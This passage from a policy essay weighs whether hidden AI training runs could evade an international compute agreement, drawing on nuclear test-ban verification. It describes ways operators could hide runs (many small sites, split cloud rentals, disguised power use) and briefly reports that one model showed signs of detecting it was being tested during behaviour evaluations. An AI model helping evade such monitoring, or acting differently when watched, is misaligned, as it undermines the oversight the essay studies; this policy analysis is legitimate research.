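An agreement could stop that growth by tracking new chips from the factory. Scher and Thiergart prefer this to searching for buildings, because fewer than 20 factories make the relevant chips and small data centres are hard to find. Koopmanschap and Barten agree that the supply chain is narrow enough to monitor. Only three companies make the fast memory the chips need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits. If monitors tracked all new production, their main concern would be chips that had disappeared before the agreement began. Trade records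 can provide evidence of those chips. In September 2026 an analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* found that the records were consistent with smugglers sending more than $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia.

### People, and sites that operators declare

Hidden training also needs people who keep quiet. Parshall estimates that a technician would have to work on each 16-chip site about once a year, so a run divided among 131 sites would need at least one or two people just for repairs. Electricians, internet providers and building staff might also notice something. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) recommends protected channels for whistleblowers, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work. Governments could start all three with little new technology, but nobody can say how well they would work, because that depends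 on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. The paper treats satellite images only as a supplement.

An operator could also declare a data centre and then use it for training that an agreement forbids. Monitors would already know where the chips were, so they would only have to find out what the chips were doing. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, recognised most training runs from the readings of a power meter outside the operator's control, even when the operator tried to disguise them. But they used simulated data, and other machinery with a regular cycle could cause false alarms. If such methods work in real data centres, the amount of compute that can be hidden will depend mostly on undeclared sites.

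### How large a hidden run could be

The public evidence does not support a single figure for concealable compute, but it does give some rough limits:

- A site just below 10,000 H100-equivalents could complete about 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, and monitors might well miss it.
- If an operator is actively hiding a site, Koopmanschap and Barten think that monitors cannot rule out one of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. The upper end would allow about 10²⁷ FLOP a year, though they consider a site that large difficult to hide.
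- All of the roughly one million H100-equivalents that may be unaccounted for could together complete about 10²⁸ FLOP a year.

The last figure is an upper limit that no operator is likely to reach. The missing chips probably belong to many different owners. Housed at one site, they would need about 1,000 MW of power, nearly as much as the largest data centre that Epoch AI lists. If they were divided among 100 sites of 10,000 chips each, the chance that every site escaped detection would be only 37 percent, even if each one had a 99 percent chance of escaping.

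Close cooperation could greatly lower the limit. With 30,000 random visits a year to the premises on Parshall's list, even a single site of 16 chips would have about a one in four chance of being visited within two years. That is more than the 10 percent risk a cautious operator would accept. The limit therefore ranges from almost nothing to 10²⁷ FLOP or more, depending mostly on how much access monitors have.

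### The evidence compared with seismology

Seismologists can estimate how likely they are to miss a test, so the 2012 committee could calculate a limit for a tester who would accept a 10 percent risk of detection. The main study on data centres says only that sites above a certain size are "mostly detectable", which isn't precise enough to calculate a 10 percent risk. Parshall gives probabilities, but they come from counting premises and assuming perfect inspections, and no inspector has tried the method on a hidden training site.

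Seismologists could also learn from their mistakes. They had hundreds of known nuclear explosions to compare with their recordings, and they later learned from Central Asian archives which Soviet tests they had missed. Researchers studying AI training have no such record of violations that monitors missed. The closest substitutes are chip smuggling and stolen electricity, and even for smuggling, researchers have to guess how much goes undetected.

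The nuclear evidence is also thin on the most important question, how well a cavity muffles an explosion, but that uncertainty mostly discourages the tester. To some extent, uncertainty also discourages a government from hiding a training run, because it does not know what its rivals' satellites and spies can find, and the data centre has to stay hidden for months. But the government can check how its site looks from above before it installs any chips, whereas a nuclear tester finds out how well a cavity works only after the explosion.

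Estimates for AI training also go out of date much faster. The rock under Novaya Zemlya carries seismic waves the same way every year, so seismologists can keep refining their formulas. A detection limit for data centres has to change as chips become more efficient and developers get better at training across several sites. Governments could improve the estimates by running trials in which one team sets up sites of known size and another tries to find them. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programmes and deliberate attempts to defeat proposed monitoring methods, which would serve much the same purpose as the Sterling test for muffled explosions.

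## Working out what a hidden training run would gain

On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. This is the strongest reason yet to doubt that hidden training runs are too small to matter. A site with 10,000 H100s, close to the smallest that monitors could expect to find, could do that much computation in about ten months. The Academy committees found a gap between the largest nuclear test a state could hide and the smallest that would give it a new strategic weapon. There seems to be no such gap for AI training, because a run that monitors might miss is as large as some that produced the world's best models.

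The total includes the training after a model's first stage, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum discussion of the disclosure. In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" leaves room for exceptions. Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more, and Nesov guesses about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Fable 5. That would take 25,000 H100s about a year. Even a site that large might stay hidden, by Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate.

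A better objection is that 10²⁶ FLOP covers only the training itself, and not the research that made such a small run sufficient. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If an H100 costs $2 an hour, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $140 million, or less than 2 percent of that. Much of the rest goes to serving customers, but some goes to experiments. A hidden developer might need only one site if it already had Anthropic's methods, but it would need far more computing or time if it had to discover them.

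### How better methods shrink a run

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same capability with less training compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives two examples. In 2017 and 2018, language model developers replaced an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, which made a huge difference. In 2022, they corrected a mistake in how they scaled up their models.

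To measure the rate of progress, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using their scores on 38 sets of test questions. They then assumed that capability depends on compute and methods in this way:

capability = k × ln(FLOP) + b

Here k is how much extra compute helps, and b is the quality of the methods. The estimate of k, 0.168, is an average from comparing models of different sizes within three Llama families, since models in the same family share the same methods. Among the most capable models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

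The true rate could be very different. Estimates from the three Llama families cut the compute needed by factors of 4, 5 and 20 a year, and the full range runs from no saving to a factor of 50. Ho and colleagues distrusted the highest estimate but saw no strong reason to leave it out. When they followed the models with the best methods instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rose to a factor of 9 a year, with a range of 3 to 40. A model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today might take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ a year from now, but the figure could fall as low as 2 × 10²⁴ or not fall at all.

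Progress may also have sped up since they collected their data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads its report as showing that Anthropic's models are improving at least twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to the research. If b rose twice as fast, the yearly saving in compute would be squared, rising from six times to about 36. But Cotra's comparison covers all progress at one company, some of which comes from using more compute. Outsiders also have little evidence to judge by. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers catch up.

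Physics keeps the yield that a thermonuclear weapon needs nearly fixed, so the 2012 committee could reuse most of the 2002 table. But a similar table for AI training could be badly out of date within a year.

### What runs of each size might produce

One can draft a table for training runs like the Academy's table for nuclear tests, but most of it has to be calculated from a few known models.

The calculation uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that Epoch AI built with the method of Ho and colleagues. Anthropic keeps its own version. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), reports Anthropic's scores for its own models and for several made by OpenAI. Seven of these models also appear in the paper by Ho and colleagues, and comparing their scores shows that one unit on the paper's scale equals about 30 points on Anthropic's. By the paper's formula, ten times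 as much compute adds 0.168 × 2.3 × 30, or between 11 and 12 points.

The calculation also needs a starting score for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, and Kaplan did not say which models were trained with less than that. The higher scores in the table assume that a run of that size can now produce a model as good as Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model, which scores 179. The lower ones assume that it can only match Fable 5, released in June 2026, which scores 170. Nesov's guesses support the lower figure, because he thinks newer methods have cut the compute needed for Fable 5 to about a third. The last column uses a formula from Ho and colleagues to convert each score into the length of task a model can often complete, measured by how long a person takes to do it.

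| Size of run (FLOP) | H100s needed for a year | Estimated score | Models with similar scores | Length of task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 1 | 124–133 | GPT-4o (127), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130) | 5 to 15 minutes |
| 10²³ | 8 | 135–145 | GPT-4.5 (137), o1 (142.5) | 20 minutes to 1 hour |
| 10²⁴ | 80 | 147–156 | o3 (149) | 1 to 4 hours |
| 10²⁵ | 800 | 158–168 | Between o3 and Fable 5 | Unknown |
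| 10²⁶ | 8,000 | 170–179 | Fable 5 (170), Fable 5.2 (179) | Unknown |
| 10²⁷ | 80,000 | 182–191 | Anthropic's best unreleased model (186) | Unknown |

Only the row for 10²⁶ is based on something close to direct evidence. The row for 10²⁷ describes a run twice as large as any known to Epoch AI. The last column stops at 10²⁴ because the best model in the data behind the formula was GPT-5, which would score about 153 on this scale.

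The scores in the top rows of the table, for the smallest runs, are probably too high. They imply that one chip working for a year could match a leading model of 2024, which is hard to believe. One reason for doubt is that k is uncertain, and the resulting error grows as runs shrink below 10²⁶ FLOP. Across the values of k from the three Llama families, the score for 10²² FLOP ranges from 115 to 146, or from well below GPT-4o to nearly o3.

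Another reason is that many improvements work best in large runs. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, for instance, grows with scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers: a new design might save 10 percent in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP but make a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient. Ho and colleagues assumed that improvements help equally at every size, because they had too little data to test this. If many recent gains appear only in large runs, small hidden runs would benefit much less from them.

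The table also doesn't link each size to something a rival would fear, which was the main purpose of the Academy's table. A score of 160 has no definite meaning for a defence planner, unlike "first work on boosted weapons". A more useful table would show how much training a model needs before it can break into a well-defended network or help someone make a biological weapon. Filling it in would require developers to publish the compute used to train the models that outsiders have tested for such abilities. For the newest models, even experienced observers like Nesov have to guess that figure.

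### Who could hide a run, and who would gain from it

The states most able to hide nuclear tests had the least to gain from them. The leading AI developers would probably be best at hiding a training run, but they would also gain a lot from it. They know the best methods, so they get the most from each chip. Suppose an agreement stopped all large runs, and one company or government secretly trained a new model a year later, using no more compute than before. By the central estimate of Ho and colleagues, a year of better methods would add about 9 points to the model's score. That is nearly the difference between Fable 5 and Fable 5.2, and the cheat could do the same again the following year. A new warhead adds little to an already large arsenal, but a better AI model can do things its predecessor could not, and nobody knows how far such improvements can go.

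Newcomers also face fewer obstacles than they would with nuclear weapons. Unlike a first low-yield test, a training run cannot overshoot, because it uses only the chips the operator has connected. If it goes wrong, the operator can go back to a saved copy and try again without alerting anyone.

A newcomer doesn't have to start from nothing either. Some developers publish the weights of their models, the numbers that training produces, and anyone who downloads these "open-weight" models can run them or train them further. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test in which one such model, GLM 5.3, worked out how to attack six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users. Anyone with a copy of the model has that ability without doing a training run.

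Open weights reduce what a newcomer would gain from training a model from scratch, which makes some hidden runs pointless. According to the table, a developer with 8 chips and a year might produce something like OpenAI's o1, but it could download GLM 5.3 instead. The runs worth hiding are those that add to a published model or go beyond it. But open weights also let a small run start close to the frontier.

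OpenAI's models show how much training after pretraining can add. Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pretraining it learns to predict text, and in reinforcement learning it practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 predicted text almost equally well, according to figures that 凤凰网 reports, so pretraining probably explains little of the difference between them. Yet their scores rose from 127 to 142.5 and then to 149. By the formula of Ho and colleagues, a developer would need about 80 times as much compute to gain those 22 points by scaling up alone. The figures do not include the compute used in the later training, which may have been large.

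A developer can also use distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The size of the final run is then misleading, because it excludes the compute somebody else used to train the stronger model. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate of algorithmic progress for this reason. Nesov suspects that Anthropic may have made one of its smaller models partly by distilling a larger one. A hidden developer could do the same with any model whose outputs it could collect, although the owner of a private model can cut off suspicious customers.

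The 2012 nuclear table left out help from other states. Latecomers to AI normally start with outside help, so an AI table that left it out would be of little use.

### What small experiments can teach

Hidden runs can also produce better methods. Developers find these mostly by trying ideas in small runs, which monitors would be very unlikely to notice. An experiment of 10²⁰ FLOP takes one H100 about three days.

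But research needs many experiments. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a simple model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the speed of progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With the same researchers but only 1 percent of the compute, a hidden laboratory would work at about an eighth of the speed of an open one. That is a serious handicap, though less than proportional to the loss of compute. The exponents are assumptions, and the labour now includes AI systems, which also need chips.

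Small experiments can also mislead. A researcher who tried the design in Davidson's example at 10²⁰ FLOP would see a gain of 10 percent and might drop it. Davidson thinks this probably slows AI companies only a little, because they probably measure their progress often. It would be a much bigger obstacle for a developer who could never do a big run.

Neither nuclear designers nor AI developers can rely on small experiments alone. The larger tests that nuclear designers eventually need are hard to hide, but the full-size run an AI developer needs to try a new method may be small enough to hide.

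### A model can be copied, but it needs chips to run

A nuclear test gives designers knowledge, but the state still has to build the weapons, which gives its rivals another chance to notice. A training run produces the model itself. Nesov guesses that recent versions of Opus, one of Anthropic's smaller models, have about 3.6 trillion weights, which at one byte each would fit on a single large hard drive. Once a hidden run is finished, inspectors who find the data centre can seize the chips but cannot be sure of finding every copy of the model. Monitors would therefore probably have to act before the run ends for verification to be effective. Even then, the operator may keep a half-trained version that is already useful.

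The best argument that a hidden training run might not change much is that using a model on a large scale also takes chips. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents has about 0.05 percent of the world's advanced AI computing. By a common rule of thumb, a model does two operations for each weight in use to produce one token, a piece of text somewhat shorter than a word. The Opus model that Nesov describes would therefore need 9 × 10¹¹ operations per token. If the chips worked as efficiently as they do in training, the site could produce about 4.4 million tokens a second, enough for 44,000 copies of the model writing 100 tokens a second each. The actual number would probably be lower, since chips are often less efficient at running models than at training them. For comparison, Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives an upper limit of nearly 2 billion AI agents that could soon be working around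 the world, if they used cheap models.

Whether tens of thousands of copies matter depends on what they do. They could not replace much of a country's workforce or run its factories, which would take far more chips than a government could easily hide. But at the price of the Firefox attacks, a spy agency would need very few copies to find weaknesses in the software its rivals use. Tens of thousands of copies working as AI researchers could also be a large addition to a laboratory, although they would compete for chips with the experiments they designed.

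The limit on chips also works only if somebody enforces it. If an agreement restricts training but lets data centres run any model, the owner of a secretly trained model could run it in ordinary data centres. Monitors would have to check which models data centres were running as well as look for training. The limit is also getting weaker. Li found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, nearly twice as much as its raw computing power did, and Stewart reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology did. A hidden site with new chips could therefore run more copies than one would expect from its FLOP.

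### Whether compute is a good measure of danger

AI safety laws in California and New York use a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP to help decide which models and developers they cover, according to 凤凰网. If companies can make leading models with less compute, such laws may not cover them. Anthropic has been asking since June 2026 for the threshold to be lowered to 10²⁵ FLOP.

A lower threshold would still be a limit on total compute, which is a poor guide to how developers used it. One alternative is to measure what a model has learned. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Laboratories would agree not to pass each limit until they could better understand and monitor their models.

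Kaplan welcomed the proposal but thought loss had serious drawbacks as a limit. Loss does not reflect what a model learns from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower on Anthropic's index, so a limit on loss could block GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, the stronger model. Developers could also make the loss look worse without harming the finished product. Kaplan would combine a limit on loss with other measures, including tests of finished models by outside evaluators who have access similar to that of the company's own staff.

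All of these measures require the developer's cooperation. Nobody running a secret data centre will report a model's loss or let evaluators test it. From outside, monitors can look for chips, buildings and electricity, which are all signs of compute. Test-ban monitors were in the same position. They could estimate an explosion's yield from its seismic waves, but the hydronuclear experiments showed that yield is a crude guide to what weapon designers learn from a test.

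Supporters of compute limits can also point out that developers still want as much compute as they can get. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and Anthropic, in an essay on competition with China, calls it the most important ingredient for building frontier models. Both statements are compatible with small final runs if most of the value comes from earlier experiments. In that case, an agreement should limit the total compute a developer spends on research. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies disclose how they divide their compute, have an outside auditor check it, and then move most of it away from making models more capable. In their example, the share used to make models more capable falls from 64 percent to 19 percent. They estimate that capping this share at 15 percent from January 2027 would delay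 runaway progress in AI research by about a year. The scheme depends on auditors knowing where the chips are, so it would not limit computing at an undeclared site, though the hidden developer would have fewer published advances to copy.

In reply to the forum's worries, Nesov said that the most dangerous abilities may need more compute than today's models do. This is possible, and it would make a hidden run of 10²⁶ FLOP less alarming than it looks in the table. But it does not help in choosing a limit, because nobody knows how much compute those abilities need, and better methods reduce the amount each year.

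A small run could also be more dangerous than its size suggests, because a developer with few chips would naturally train a smaller model with a great deal of reinforcement learning. Kaplan worries that limits on pretraining would push laboratories in the same direction. When Anthropic checked four recent models for bad behaviour, the smallest, Haiku 5.5, scored worst (3.19) and the largest, Fable 5.2, scored best (2.67). The evidence is preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 also showed the most signs of detecting that it was being tested. But it raises the possibility that a hidden run could produce a badly trained model that harms its own developer as well as everyone else. Nuclear testing has no close equivalent, since a hidden bomb test mainly helps the state that carries it out.

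Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that looking for hidden sites is the first kind of enforcement to fail as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls. Tracking chips from the factory would work for longer, because inspectors would not have to decide how large a run must be to matter. Their analysis covers only specialised AI chips, and they leave open what a developer could do with large numbers of ordinary gaming cards.

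## Setting a training limit with a margin for hidden runs

The "too small to matter" argument could still hold for AI if monitors kept hidden training runs well below the compute needed for a decisive gain, meaning one that other states could not offset. Hidden runs would have to stay below that level long enough for those states to find and stop them. Better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given gain, so an agreement could meet this condition when states sign it but not a few years later.

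Whether a secretly trained model would be decisive depends partly on what models everyone else has. If an agreement lets states keep using the models that exist today, the United States or China would gain little from secretly training another of the same quality, but a state without access to those models might gain a great deal.

### The limits that people have proposed

Four proposals from 2025 specify a limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than people at every mental task. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) sets out a design for a "Compute Pause Button". The other two are Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) and *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea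 Miotti and colleagues. The table gives the limits as Koopmanschap and Barten list them, with processing speeds converted to H100s.

| Proposal | Bans training above | Licence or monitoring above | Limit on clusters or speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | Clusters above 16 H100s only in declared sites |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | None listed | None listed |
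| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP a second (about 10,000 H100s) |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP a second (about 100,000 H100s) |

The second row is more tentative than it looks, because Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10²⁵ FLOP only as an example of an initial ceiling that would bring closer scrutiny.

Scher and colleagues chose 10²⁴ FLOP because nobody knows how large a dangerous run would be, and they thought a limit set too high would do far more harm than one set too low. In August 2025 their limit was slightly below the compute used for some models near the frontier, such as DeepSeek-V3 (about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP). They expected models of that size to be safe with the methods of the time, and wanted some room for better methods. Much of that room may already be gone. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold a year, a run of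 10²⁴ FLOP in December 2026 can match one that took about 10²⁵ FLOP in August 2025.

The draft's cluster limit is meant to fit its training limits. By the draft's calculation, 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Hobbyists could therefore run small projects without monitoring, and nobody could easily reach the banned size with one unregistered cluster. But ten such clusters linked together could reach it in about ten weeks. The draft forbids linking them, so monitors would have to find out whether anyone had.

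The draft also limits further training of existing models to 10²³ FLOP. When Scher and colleagues wrote, between 50 and 100 models had taken more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and many were free to download. An agreement cannot stop people from using the copies they have, but it might stop them from greatly improving those models. This limit would be hard to enforce, because a single unregistered cluster could reach it in about ten weeks.

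A limit of 10²⁷ FLOP would barely affect current development, because it is twice the compute of the largest known training run and at least ten times what most of Anthropic's 2026 models took to train. The speed limit in *A Narrow Path* is much stricter for a single site, which would need nearly eight years under it to reach 10²⁷ FLOP at typical efficiency.

As with nuclear tests, governments choosing among these limits must weigh what a limit forbids against how well monitors can detect violations. Monitors would have a fair chance of finding a run above 10²⁷ FLOP, since it would take about 80,000 H100s running for a year, but that limit would let developers legally train models stronger than today's. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would forbid those models, but a hidden site with 10,000 H100s could exceed it a hundredfold in a year. Scher and colleagues cite the 150 kt limit on nuclear tests as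 a precedent for a numerical cap. It shows that rivals can agree on a number, but that number was far above the smallest explosion monitors could detect.

### Whether anyone makes the Academy's argument for AI

Scher and colleagues come closest to working out what a state could gain from hidden runs, but they do not assess each size of run that a state might hide. They think it is probably safe to leave training unmonitored if 16 H100s could do it in a realistic time. They also discuss secret state projects, and admit that gathering chips into declared sites may not give rivals enough assurance. Koopmanschap and Barten and Parshall write about finding hidden sites but do not discuss what undetected runs could produce.

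The Academy committees could accept that monitors would miss some tests because none of those tests would be a catastrophe. Scher and colleagues compare creating a single superintelligence to a full-scale nuclear war and say it must not happen even once. They can tolerate missed violations only if each is far too small to lead to a superintelligence, so they need a wider margin than the Academy did.

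### How long a margin lasts

The margin here is the compute needed for a decisive gain divided by concealable compute. If the compute needed falls by a factor F each year and concealable compute rises by a factor R, the margin lasts for this many years:

years = ln(margin) ÷ ln(F × R)

Suppose a dangerous run needs 100 times as much compute as anyone can hide. The table shows how long that margin would last. The last column uses the 1.6-fold yearly improvement in chip efficiency, which lets a site of the same size and power do more training.

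| Yearly fall in compute needed | Concealable compute stays the same | Concealable compute rises 1.6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Sixfold | 2.6 years | 2.0 years |
| Threefold | 4.2 years | 2.9 years |
| 1.5-fold | 11 years | 5.3 years |

Ho and colleagues' central estimate is sixfold, and Scher and colleagues use an older estimate of threefold. Parshall takes the lowest rate from Robi Rahman's work, which assumed it for a world in which a treaty restricts research, so it is a guess about how well such restrictions would work.

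Widening the margin tenfold adds only 1.3 years at the sixfold rate. To last ten years, the margin would have to be a factor of about 60 million at that rate, 59,000 at the threefold rate, or 58 at the 1.5-fold rate. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades, which is possible only if progress in methods nearly stops.

A margin of 100 probably does not exist now. Without access to a rival's territory, monitors might miss a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, so a decisive gain would have to take at least 10²⁸ FLOP, 20 times the largest known run. If close inspection limited hidden runs to 10²⁴ FLOP, a decisive gain would have to take only 10²⁶ FLOP or more. That condition is more plausible for a leading power, which already has models trained with about that much compute. For a state without such models, a decisive gain could take less.

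Concealable compute could also rise as developers get better at dividing runs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares this to the way money launderers split large deposits. A developer could rent from several cloud companies and keep each part of a run below the reporting threshold. The paper cites research showing that large-scale training can work with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth between chips, and warns that within a decade monitors could lose the ability to detect leading runs. Tracking all new chips would slow the rise in concealable compute.

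### Slowing the fall in compute needs

The draft treaty would ban research that makes general-purpose AI much cheaper to train, as well as work on more efficient AI chips and on training outside monitored sites. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal. Inspectors would check that monitored training runs used only methods from an approved list. An unfamiliar method would be evidence that someone had done banned research.

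Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea. They argue that a limit on compute alone would let capabilities keep improving through better methods. Eventually home computers could train dangerous models, and governments would have to monitor those computers too or give up. At the sixfold rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take 10²² in about five years, an amount 16 H100s could perform in a week.

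One legal objection is that the courts have never settled whether the closest precedent for a ban on AI research is constitutional. That precedent is an American law that treats some information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine from publishing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide.

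Such a ban would also be hard to verify. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Governments could interview many of these people and track where they work. But tens of millions of people may have basic technical knowledge of AI, and the draft acknowledges that a few researchers with ordinary computers would be much harder to notice than a large project. A government that hides a training run could presumably hide some research as well.

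The plan is also out of date in one important way. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues did not think existing models could do much to advance AI research, but models now do a growing share of it at the leading companies. Limits on human researchers would therefore slow progress much less unless governments also controlled what existing models worked on. The draft describes such controls as more intrusive and harder to verify than a limit on training.

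Progress may also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer design alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. A similar discovery would reduce a margin of 100 to about 14. At the 1.5-fold annual rate, the margin would then last between six and seven years instead of 11, and there might be no warning if the discoverer kept the advance secret.

An agreement could instead lower its limits as methods improve. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that a panel of experts use broad tests of models' ability and lower the limit whenever a model reaches a given score with less compute than before. Their proposal includes a safety margin because such tests are imprecise. Under the draft treaty, the head of its technical body could change a limit at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. These procedures keep the rules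 up to date for law-abiding developers but do not help monitors find smaller sites, so a lower limit would not by itself restore the margin against cheating.

### Finding a run in time

Paul Nitze's standard for arms treaties requires detecting a violation early enough to deny the violator the benefit of it. For AI, that probably means detecting a training run before it ends, because the operator can copy a finished model. A site with 10,000 H100s would take about ten months to complete 10²⁶ FLOP, and one with 100,000 would take about a month. The larger site is easier to find but leaves much less time to act.

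Parshall's inspectors aim for a 95 percent chance of finding a run within two years, which would use up most of a 2.6-year margin. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP divided among 131 small sites, the same rate of visits would give a roughly even chance of finding it within six months and a 77 percent chance within a year. Hurrying would not help an operator avoid detection, because finishing in six months would take about four times as many sites, and inspectors would be just as likely to find one before the run ended. It would, however, leave other governments less time to respond.

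Finding one site would not stop the run either. The other 130 sites would still have more than 99 percent of the chips and could continue training while investigators traced them.

Operators would also take more risks for a decisive gain. By Parshall's rule for a rational violator, an operator that valued the model at nine times the penalty would accept any risk of detection below 90 percent. However, raising the chance of finding a run from 95 to 99 percent would take only about 1.4 times as many visits.

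The draft treaty would require a state under suspicion to reply within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the treaty's executive council called for an inspection, the state would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, and officials could watch the site in the meantime. If everyone cooperated, inspectors could arrive in little more than a week.

The council would decide by consensus and would at first have only two members, the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The test-ban treaty is stricter, since its council can approve an inspection over the suspected country's objection. The draft also allows at most 20 of these inspections a year in any one country, so random visits on the scale Parshall describes would need a separate programme.

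### Responding without leaving the agreement

The 2012 National Research Council committee asked whether the United States would have to resume testing if another state tested in secret. The equivalent question for AI is whether law-abiding states could deal with a hidden run without starting large runs of their own.

Under the draft treaty, states would respond to a violation mainly by stopping the violator. The council could demand more monitoring, require the state to give up chips or call for sanctions. If these measures failed, states could take "Protective Actions", which include sabotage by hacking, seizing chips and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

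Scher and colleagues cite attacks on Iran's nuclear programme as precedents, including the American and Israeli air strikes of June 2025. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. A strike on a data centre in the United States or China could start a war between nuclear powers, and the country attacked might retaliate even if it had promised not to. The threat of force is therefore least believable against these two countries, which are also the best able to train a powerful model in secret. Sanctions are safer, but they did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons.

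States could also rely on the models and chips they already had. Law-abiding states together would have far more computing power than a hidden site, and could run thousands of times as many copies of existing models. They could use these copies, for example, to find and repair weaknesses in software before the violator could exploit them. This might be enough against a slightly better model, but it would be less reassuring against one that could rapidly improve itself or find kinds of attack that older models missed.

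States that had complied could respond very quickly with a training run of their own if the agreement let them. A million H100s, about a fifth of what Google has, could in theory complete 10²⁶ FLOP in three days. Preparing the run would take much longer, and states that had obeyed a research ban might lack the violator's methods. Still, keeping the ability to respond would reduce what anyone could expect to gain by cheating.

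Scher and colleagues regard the same ability mainly as a danger, because a state that decided to break out of the treaty could also move fast. A breakout might take a decade or more if governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, but Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI. Their draft lets the technical body approve exceptions to the training limit, but the United States and China could each veto one. A violator on the council could therefore stop others from legally catching up.

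Withdrawing from the draft treaty would not help a state much. A state that left the test ban could test again, but one that left this treaty would first have to give 12 months' notice and remove or disable its large clusters. If it then resumed dangerous work, it could become a target of Protective Actions. The draft deliberately makes withdrawal unattractive to prevent a race, but this leaves law-abiding states with few good options if they cannot stop a hidden run before it ends.

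### A leaky agreement or none

Even if hidden runs matter, an agreement that fails to stop all of them could be better than no agreement. The 2002 Academy committee made this kind of comparison for nuclear tests. A similar comparison for AI would cover three worlds: no agreement, an agreement that everyone obeys, and one that someone secretly breaks.

Without an agreement, companies and governments would train the largest models they could afford. Aguirre argues that countries are racing for an advantage they will not get, because no state could control the superintelligence it built. Scher and colleagues fear human extinction and consider even a 10 percent chance of it unacceptable. If everyone obeyed an agreement, these dangers would grow much more slowly. But people would lose the benefits of better models, the United States would give up its lead, and inspectors might learn commercial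 or military secrets.

The case for a leaky agreement is that a state that cheats would usually do less in secret than it would have done openly. A state that can hide 10,000 H100s could use many times that number if training were legal. It could also hire freely and learn from published research. Secrecy would slow its work, and whistleblowers could report the hidden project. Fewer developers would work near the frontier, so there would be fewer chances for one to lose control of a model. The agreement would also delay progress everywhere else, giving researchers more time to work out how to make powerful AI safe.

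The opposing argument is that only the law-abiding would slow down. In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. An agreement that missed hidden runs could have a similar effect without anyone noticing, and the new leader would be a government willing to deceive its rivals. Its project would have no outside evaluators and little contact with safety researchers elsewhere. Other governments might feel safe and neglect their defences. A government that cheated on an AI limit could overtake everyone, whereas one that cheated on the nuclear test ban would still face rivals with better-tested weapons.

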